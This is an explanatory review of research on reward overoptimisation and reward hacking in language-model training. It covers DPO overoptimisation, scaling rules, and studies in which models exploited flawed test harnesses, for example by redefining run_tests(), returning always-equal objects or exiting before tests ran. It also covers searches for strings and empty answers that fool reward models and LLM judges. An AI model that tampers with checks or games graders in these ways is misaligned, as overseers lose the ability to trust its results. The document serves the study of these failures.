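Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different penalties for wrong predictions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data with seven values of λ. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against the human-written ones.

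With all three methods, the share of wins rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its start. Under weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about 25% of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data don't establish which formula describes the rise and fall.

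Model size had a strong effect here. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference to overoptimisation. In a direct method, the policy and the implied reward model are the same network, so a smaller policy also means a worse reward model.

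Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse, so these models had not simply learned to write longer summaries. The implied reward model's accuracy on comparisons was also little use for predicting overoptimisation, since it had no discernible relationship with summary quality among models of the same size.

Whether this counts as reward gaming is debatable. Rafailov and colleagues say the idea is not well defined for direct methods. The policy never tries out new responses and gets a score for them, so it can't discover an error the way an Atari agent does. The problem arises because the comparisons leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and the data contain two conflicting labels, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. DPO's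 penalty is smallest whenever A and B have equal implied rewards, which here means equal probabilities. A policy can meet this condition by giving A and B 50% each (in the limit, with C at zero), or by giving them 1% each and C 98%, although nobody has judged C. In tests on a small artificial problem, all three methods did shift probability to sequences absent from the data.

GPT-4's verdicts may also differ from people's. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold reward model as the judge and found the same pattern on the summarisation task. Direct methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined as the KL divergence grew.

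### How far more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues showed that more labels help, but they had no simple rule for how much. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy.

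The rule comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, they carry no information about any others. The best that a policy can do with the data is to pick the best of the roughly 2pM responses that are both suitable and known. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), which supplies the limit from the data. A separate argument shows that a policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most σ√(2K). Together, these give

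gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

For example, with σ = 1, p = 1% and 100,000 comparisons, the data term is log 2,001, or 7.6. The upper limit on the gain rises with KL up to 7.6 nats, then stays at 3.9. With a million comparisons, the data term is 9.9 and the limit levels off at 4.5, which is 14% higher for ten times as many labels.

More data do support more optimisation, as Gao and colleagues found, but each extra nat of useful KL requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Engineers who increase the optimisation and the labels by the same factor may therefore end up with too much of one relative to the other. Which one is in excess depends on the optimisation method, because under best-of-n, KL grows only logarithmically with the number of samples.

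The bound limits the gain but does not imply a fall. If the proxy reward equalled the expected true reward given the comparisons, maximising it would also maximise the expected true reward, and the curve would level off at the ceiling. In this model, a decline occurs only if the proxy misestimates this expected reward from its data, as trained networks evidently do.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, more than ten times the size of the one used in 2022. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. The table shows how well four formulas fit this peak for the smallest proxy, with 1 being a perfect fit.

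| The peak gain grows with | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they can't distinguish √log M from log M for this proxy. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the trend was the same but the fit was slightly looser.

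The experiment covers a narrower range of optimisation than the rule. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples amounts to about 8 nats, while the chat assistants of 2022 moved by tens of nats during reinforcement learning. The researchers selected from the starting policy's responses, or reweighted them to approximate the result of training, but did not train any policy. They enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may reflect the variety of prompts more than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and trained policies to future work.

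### Predicting when gaming begins

A curve of average reward shows where the true reward peaks, but engineers may also want to know when gaming will begin in a training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this before the run starts. All of their rewards are programmed, so their results apply to learned reward models only by analogy.

The task is to solve programming problems. A solution earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the full set of tests or a weaker check included as a deliberate loophole. In one version, the weaker check runs a test function that the model can write itself, which is closer to tampering than to gaming. In the other, it runs only the examples shown in the problem, so the model can game it by hard-coding their answers. A correct solution and an exploit can earn the same 3.5 points, so the reward does not favour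 the correct one.

Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions exploit the loophole. They recorded 325 runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. The onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of solutions sampled per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings. Sampling more solutions could lead to an earlier onset, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit that training can reinforce.

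Their simulator, SimHack, tracks three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, exploits the loophole, or does neither. It does not model the network itself. At each simulated step, it draws some outcomes and updates the probabilities, using rules fitted to a few real runs. Success on one problem can change the probabilities for others, which lets an exploit spread.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight sets of training conditions, in the version where the model can write its own tests. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs under the same conditions were off by 23.5%. For one of the eight sets, both errors were zero, probably because no run reached the onset and the scoring rule assigns the final step in that case.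 Without that set, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems that should delay the onset. In real training runs, the onset came 96.6% later on average than under four standard orderings. One of the standard orderings put the problems most prone to exploitation first, so the delay relative to a random order may be smaller. Every run had the same loophole and the same reward for using it. A developer who trained for a fixed number of steps could have seen mostly honest solutions under one ordering and mostly exploits under another.

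## Experiments that vary the size and ability of the agent

Two agents trained for equally long on the same flawed reward can behave differently because one is more capable. To test whether weaker agents game the reward less, researchers hold it fixed and vary the agent. Gao and colleagues did this with a learned reward model and found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised at almost the same KL divergence. Most other studies of this kind use programmed rewards whose flaws the experimenters chose or at least knew about.

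A programmed reward resembles a frozen reward model, since neither is updated with new labels during training. But a programmed reward has few flaws, and they are usually deliberate, whereas a learned reward model can be wrong wherever its labels don't cover the input. These studies are therefore better evidence about how an agent's ability affects its search for flaws than about how many flaws a learned reward model has.

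### Sudden shifts in simulated traffic and epidemics

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote a true reward for each flawed one. Their main measure of ability was the size of the agent's networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

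In five of the nine cases, larger networks lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | Lower true reward with larger networks? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
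| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

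The clearest shift came in a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and the others follow a model of human driving. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars so that they never merged. Highway traffic then no longer had to brake, and the average speed rose because highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars. The average commute became much longer, since the stopped cars never arrived.

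In the COVID-19 task, the agent tightens or loosens social distancing rules each day. The larger network tightened them earlier than the smaller one, before intensive-care units began to fill. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewards. The true reward also accounts for the political damage of imposing restrictions when the public sees little sign of an epidemic.

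Greater ability was harmless in one version of Riverraid. The proxy rewarded the pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents exploited a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level.

The diabetes result depends on what counts as the true reward. Larger networks did more to protect the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. With an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues judged the treatment as a patient who wants the cheapest option would. Laidlaw and colleagues, in their own diabetes experiment, treated the patient's health as the goal and the emphasis on cost as the flaw, and by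 that standard Pan and colleagues' larger networks did better.

Pan and colleagues tested three other kinds of ability, each in a single simulator. When a traffic agent could control its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. When more testing gave the COVID-19 agent better information about infections, the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, training for longer on a proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table shows no such fall for larger networks with what appears to be the same proxy, so enlarging the network does not have the same effect as training for longer.

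All these networks were tiny compared with language models. The researchers' example of an acceptable agent had one hidden layer of four units in the merging task with the speed proxy, and two layers of 96 units in another traffic task. The size at which an agent becomes dangerous seems to depend on the task, and it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

These agents exploited their rewards only through their behaviour in the environment, so a learned reward model could fail in the same way. If its training labels never reflected political cost, it would probably omit that cost too. The proxy and true rewards were also positively correlated in most cases, even for fully trained agents, which is a reason to distrust a learned reward that merely agrees with human judgement on average. The programmed highway reward stayed wrong, but a person watching would probably notice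 the stopped cars, and their feedback during training could then correct a learned reward.

### A threshold in one task and none in another

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a size threshold for language models. They trained models to solve programming-contest problems with a proxy reward, the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete set. The true reward came from a complete set. A model could pass the incomplete tests without solving the problem by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program before a test could fail, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. These tricks interfere with the scoring process, so they are closer to tampering than to gaming. A solution counted as an exploit if its proxy reward was at least 0.8 and its true reward was below 0.1.

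The researchers trained models from Qwen2.5, an open model family, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also showed each model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how the exploit worked. The last column of the table gives the share of exploits for which other language models rated all three answers as clear and specific.

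| Parameters | Exploits after training | Exploits explained when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, but three sizes can't show whether the rate jumps or rises steadily between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The comparison may also mix base and instruction-tuned models. The 62% for the 7-billion model equals the paper's figure for a base model, whereas the 14-billion results match its main, instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning raised the share of exploits explained in all three model families tested, so it may account for some of the difference between 7 and 14 billion.

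Giving every model the same training budget also complicates the comparison. The 14-billion-parameter model began exploiting the tests in at least a quarter of its solutions only at about step 164, late in its training. A smaller model that learns more slowly could look safe at the end of the same budget and start exploiting the tests soon afterwards.

Çağatan and Zhao found no such threshold when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. In the boat race, models of every size learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, compared with roughly 50 for an agent that sails laps.

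Their other test of gaming was Absent Supervisor, in which a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that lowers the agent's proxy reward only when a supervisor is present. The tile always lowers the true reward. With 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the true reward stayed near zero, far below the proxy. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. With 14 billion, the proxy reward was about 40 and the true reward about 25. The paper describes the gap as narrowing at 14 billion, but it is 15 for both sizes according to these rounded figures. The researchers also stopped the 14-billion runs in these two gridworlds before they had converged, because of the cost.

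Both studies used the same training method and closely related models, although the coding study used versions specialised for code. The difference in results is therefore more likely to come from the tasks. The boat race exploit is stepping forward and then back, which a model of any size will try almost at once. The coding exploit, making an object equal to everything, requires some knowledge of Python and a reason to use it.

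A large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed laps as intended in the boat race without any training on it and earned a proxy reward of 24, slightly more than the smaller models got from their loop after training. The smaller models would have earned no less by sailing laps, but they never did so during training, and GRPO can reinforce only what a model tries. A small reward for randomness did not get them out of the loop, and a larger one made their output incoherent. In Absent Supervisor, the models kept taking the shortcut even when the researchers prompted them to explore, gave them a longer memory of their moves or credited individual steps more precisely.

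The two studies also define gaming differently. When a coding model fails both sets of tests, the result counts as an ordinary failure, which helps keep the smallest model's gaming rate low. In the gridworlds, a gap between the proxy and true rewards counts as evidence of gaming, even if both have improved. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a true reward of about −29 in the boat race and −63 in Absent Supervisor, so training raised the true reward in both. Neither case would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to fall below that of the starting policy.

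Greater ability can also prevent gaming. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned a true reward of −9, while the reasoning model, which has the same number of parameters, earned 48. Telling the Instruct model to complete laps raised its reward only to 22. Parameter count is evidently a poor measure of ability when models also differ in how they reason.

The boat's loop is a more useful guide to how agents might game learned rewards than the coding tricks. A reward model could easily overrate movement across an arrow tile, but if it scores programs from their text alone, there is no test run for a program to end early.

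### How a small model finds a loophole

*Steering RL Training* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, learned to cheat in every observed run without interventions. The model solves programming exercises from the website LeetCode. It is told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will check its solution, but not that it can replace this function by defining its own. A solution counts as an exploit if it passes the model's own run_tests() and fails the real tests.

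Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its responses. After 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, exploits outnumbered correct answers. After 200 steps, the model exploited the loophole on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the function. Models trained without the loophole almost never did this. A run took about three hours on four H200 graphics cards.

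The rare behaviour may have taken over because training sampled so many responses. Each training step used 256, so a rate of 0.09% gives about one attempt every four or five steps, and a 99% chance of at least one attempt over 20 steps. The model could therefore find the loophole by occasionally writing its own test function, without understanding the loophole in advance.

Training then favoured the exploit because the model was weak at the honest task. Before training, it solved about 20% of the training problems. A response earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and GRPO compared 16 responses to the same problem. If one response replaces the tests and the other 15 fail, its reward is almost four standard deviations above the group's average. If the other 15 solve the problem, all 16 earn 3.5 points and the exploit has no advantage. The exploit also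 works on every problem, unlike an honest solution to a single problem. A weaker agent can therefore gain more from a loophole than a stronger one, if it can use the loophole.

Replacing a test function is tampering with a programmed reward, but the same reasoning applies to learned reward models. If good answers are hard to produce and a poor answer with some rare feature scores highly, training will reinforce that feature.

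A larger model does not necessarily learn to exploit its reward faster. *Investigating reward hacking*, a post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a flawed checker that accepts it, and a secure checker supplies the true result. The researchers added hints from which a model could work out each exploit. They tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure rewards grew five times more slowly than the reward itself, and some of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

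EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily carry a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. The design of the environment probably matters too. In the LeetCode environment, one short trick works on all 992 training problems, so each success reinforces a behaviour that also works on the next problem. With 26 types of trick spread over 750 problems, each type works on about 29 problems on average, and some are hard to carry out.

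### Whether exploits carry over to new tasks

An agent that has learned one exploit might find others faster. To test this, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. During fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate worked examples and received no reward.

When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded on about 35% of the new exploit types. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits on about 25%, but the larger Qwen3-32B did so on fewer than 5%. The small Qwen3-4B failed to find many of the exploits and often got difficult cases wrong when it tried to solve problems honestly. It had mastered the LeetCode loophole, though, so whether a model is too weak to exploit a loophole depends on the loophole.

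In a later experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, EleutherAI tracked unprompted exploits of types absent from the fine-tuning data. The rate was 0.03% at the first checkpoint and 61% at the last one measured. Four of the more complicated types did not appear in about 4,000 attempts at each of the first three checkpoints, but they eventually reached 44%.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that learned a wide range of context-specific tricks and a slight preference for using them over honest attempts. The model sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar environments, but it also missed shortcuts obvious to the researchers. The post reports real but limited transfer to tasks other than coding.

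All these exploits target software that checks code, so the results can't show whether a policy that fools one learned reward model would also fool another. They suggest that an agent's training history can matter as much as its size. Of two equally able models, one may game a new reward sooner because it has already been rewarded for a similar exploit.

### Why a weak agent may not game

A weak agent may fail to exploit a flawed reward because it cannot find the loophole, cannot carry out the exploit, or never happens to try it and so never earns the reward. All three give the same low rate of gaming, but they have different implications for a stronger agent or a longer run.

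An agent that fails to recognise a flaw even when asked to look for it cannot deliberately exploit it, but may still do so by accident. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study by Beigi and colleagues seems to have had trouble recognising flaws, since it could explain only 10% of the exploits that the researchers showed it. EleutherAI looked for signs of recognition by searching its model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At the third checkpoint, early in fine-tuning, 62.5% of successful exploits came with no such word. By the fifth, this had fallen to about 17%. The early exploits looked accidental, but reinforcement learning can still reinforce exploits that an agent finds by accident.

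An agent may identify a loophole but lack the skill to use it. One of EleutherAI's harder exploits requires a program to change its own test inputs to match cases whose answers it has. A model could identify this exploit and still write code that crashes. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the small merging agents of 2022. Holding a car still requires only a constant output, which even the smallest network can produce, so training probably just failed to lead them to that behavior.

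The remaining possibility is that an agent could find and use the loophole but never tries it during training. Qwen3-32B is probably an example, since its exploit rate was about 35% when asked for exploits and under 5% otherwise. Comparing prompted and unprompted behaviour is a practical way to detect this, but if a model fails when prompted, the comparison doesn't show whether it lacked the insight to find the loophole or the skill to use it.

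More training weakens this protection. The LeetCode run sampled 51,200 responses over 200 steps. If a model tries an exploit once in a million responses, a run of that length has a 5% chance of containing at least one attempt, and a run 100 times as long has a chance of over 99%. A test before training that finds no exploits is only modest reassurance. If the true rate is 0.05%, 4,000 test attempts have a 14% chance of containing no exploit, but the LeetCode run would be expected to contain about 25.

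Once training has made an exploit common, the exploit can return quickly even after further training suppresses it. Beigi and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on the flawed tests for about 180 steps, then on the complete tests for another 80. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain the exploits about as well as before. When the researchers restored the flawed tests, the model resumed regular exploiting within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

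A policy often needs no insight or skill to benefit from an error in a learned reward model. The summarisation policies of 2020 gained reward by writing longer summaries, and the chat assistants of 2022 gained it by recommending therapy. Small models produce both kinds of text from the start, which may be why policy size made so little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A reward model may also have errors that only strange, precisely constructed inputs can trigger, and a small policy might never produce one by chance.

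## Direct searches for inputs that fool a reward model

Researchers can look for a reward model's errors without waiting for a policy to produce them. Some alter responses of known quality and check whether the model still ranks them correctly. Others search specifically for inputs that the model scores wrongly. Either method can show that an error exists, but ordinary training might never reach it. A few studies have both searched a reward model for errors and trained a policy on it, so the search and training results can be compared.

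### What counts as an error

Showing that a reward model has made an error takes scores for two answers to the same question. A single score has no correct value, because the comparisons used to train the model determine only differences between scores. For example, if a poor answer scores 3 and a better one scores 2, the model has ranked them wrongly. An image classifier can be shown to fail with a single output, because each image, such as a photograph of a cat, has a correct label.

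*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of responses in which the better one is known, applies the same kind of change to both, and checks whether the reward model still ranks the better one first. It doesn't require a response to keep the same score whenever its meaning is unchanged, because a change can preserve meaning and still affect quality. For example, putting quotation marks around a response arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a lower score.

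In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) also define failure by comparison, as a case where the reward model scores one response higher but people, or a substitute for them, prefer the other. In their view, the only reliable existing measure of robustness was how long a policy could train before gaming began. That is expensive to measure with human evaluators, who can also miss small declines.

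Errors are easier to define when each question has a reference answer. Many developers now train policies with a language model as the judge. The judge reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A response that contains no answer is wrong whatever the question, so the judge makes an error whenever it accepts one. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts.

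### Tests written in advance

RewardBench is a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. Wu and colleagues altered its examples in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and reformatted code, and tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped substantially across the models, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original test no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

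RewardBench's mathematics problems have a flaw. The final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

A policy could exploit that preference by putting its wrong answers in boxes. It could not exploit many of the other changes, because they either alter the prompt, which the policy doesn't write, or degrade both responses equally. A low score on this benchmark shows that irrelevant features affect a reward model's rankings, but not how much a policy could gain from them.

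Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges ten responses with no content for questions from five benchmarks. Any policy can write these responses, which include a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table gives the average false positive rate and the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are models trained specifically to check answers.

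| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose judges in this table, so the rates describe the judges of 2024 and 2025.

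Tests on ordinary answers did not reveal these failures. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably prevent the failures. This lowered the average failure rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%.

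### Searches guided by the reward model

For very short responses, a search can cover every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used each of ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

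The smallest model gave its highest scores to sensible words such as "love" and "wonder", but the models disagreed considerably. In a second test, the models ranked 7,350 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors choose between pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two reward models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the website's visitors, the average was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs.

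Some of the largest gaps came from reward models undervaluing a term. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. Undervaluing a term can distort what a policy writes, but the policy can't exploit the error to raise its reward.

Longer responses are too numerous to score one by one, so Christian and colleagues used the smallest model's gradients to guide a search. For the question about the greatest thing, that model gave its highest-scoring single token about 4.6 and a three-token answer containing "LIFE" 9.4. Many of the highest-scoring longer responses were ungrammatical. One answer to a question about the worst thing ever scored 7.5, although it was a string of barely connected words ending in praise for the answer itself. Christian and colleagues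 say it is unclear how such preferences affect training with a KL penalty.

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, initialized from the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to search for responses that fool a target reward model. The policy's reward is higher when the target model scores a response highly and a second reward model scores it poorly. The policy receives this reward only if the target model's score exceeds its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt.

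The second reward model is used to separate bad responses from good ones. If the attacker maximised only the target's score, it might write better answers. Rewarding only disagreement would not be enough either, because two reward models can both give a response a very high score and still differ on the exact score.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two proxy reward models is a sign of low response quality, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was close to zero (−0.05) for ordinary responses but −0.70 for the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much larger. Disagreement is therefore informative about quality mainly when it is large.

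In this synthetic setting, the attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts, even under a strict standard that required the proxy to score the response above average and the gold model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

The researchers then attacked three of the leading reward models on RewardBench. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. The last column gives the result for a policy trained only to raise the reward, for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance.

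| Reward model | Parameters | Adv-RM attacks that succeeded | Successes by an overoptimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

Bukharin and colleagues claim in their introduction that the attacks succeeded over 80% of the time against all three models, though the human judgements support a slightly lower rate for the largest. Language models used as judges gave different figures. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, and they suggest that the attacks may fool such judges too.

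Each reward model had its own weakness. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to responses without punctuation. Attacks found on one of the two Nemotron models did not work on the other.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for short strings that fool judges that answer yes or no. They searched among strings to which the judge assigned high probability, and kept those that changed its verdict on a wrong response from no to yes. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string found for that combination fooled the judge on over 90% of the questions when it replaced the whole response.

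That figure is an upper limit, because the pool for a single combination could contain hundreds of strings. The median string worked on 30% of questions. When Li and colleagues instead appended the strings to an incorrect solution, the rate was 58% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

### Retraining on the errors found

An error found by a search can become a training example. Bukharin and colleagues created about 1,000 pairs, each with an ordinary response marked as better than one of the attacker's. They added these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. No person labelled any of these pairs, so a good response that the second reward model wrongly scored low would have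 entered the data as a bad one.

A policy trained on the new reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model (the introduction gives only the higher figure). Two language models and another reward model judged this improvement on 128 prompts. In the synthetic setting, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was longer training before the reward fell. The method took three times as much compute as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's responses are too alike.

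Wu and colleagues paraphrased responses automatically, rather than searching for errors to train on, and penalised the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. This also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. On ordinary conversations, the loss of accuracy after all the changes shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points. Part of that improvement is due to lower accuracy on the unaltered conversations, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Accuracy on the altered examples rose by 3 to 4 points in three of the four categories and fell by 2 points in the fourth, safety.

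Wu and colleagues used the new reward model to select the best of 64 responses, and also to train a policy on such selections. The resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using a conventional reward model. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so it may have favoured a reward model trained on its own writing.

Zhao and colleagues made a judge harder to fool by adding simple examples of wrong answers to its training data. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. Before any training as a judge, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of empty responses on average. Training on 160,000 ordinary examples reduced the rate to 1.1%, and adding the fragments reduced it to 0.1%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Agreement with human graders was about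 the same with the fragments (0.90) as without them (0.91).

A retrained reward model can still be fooled even when a new search finds nothing. Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on strings found with other models. A new search of the retrained judge found no working string, but such a search had found few even before retraining. A fresh set of 3,954 strings found with other models still fooled the retrained judge on about 12% of questions. Adv-RM can also miss failures. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that if both reward models overrate the same bad response, the attacker is not rewarded for producing it.

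### Whether larger reward models are more robust

Gao and colleagues found that policies could optimise further against larger reward models before the gold reward fell. The search studies don't show an equally clear benefit from size. Wu and colleagues report that smaller and larger reward models lost similar amounts of accuracy on altered text.

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test, giving the empty responses to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest false positive rate, but its agreement with human graders was only 0.10. Its low rate is not evidence of good judgment, since a judge that rejected every response would have a false positive rate of zero. On all five benchmarks, the rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues offer only a preliminary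 hypothesis about the cause.

These Qwen models were general-purpose chat models, not specially trained as judges. After such training, size mattered little. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of empty responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8%.

In the attacks by Bukharin and colleagues, the success rate fell from 100% at 27 billion parameters to 79% at 340 billion. The drop may not be due to size, because the three reward models also differ in their training data and starting models, and the attacker did not use the same second reward model against all of them. With 50 pairs per model, the gap between the 83% and 79% success rates is also well within the margin of error. Li and colleagues' main measure cannot show a difference between sizes, because their pools of strings fooled both the 4-billion and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges on 100% of questions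 in all four sets.

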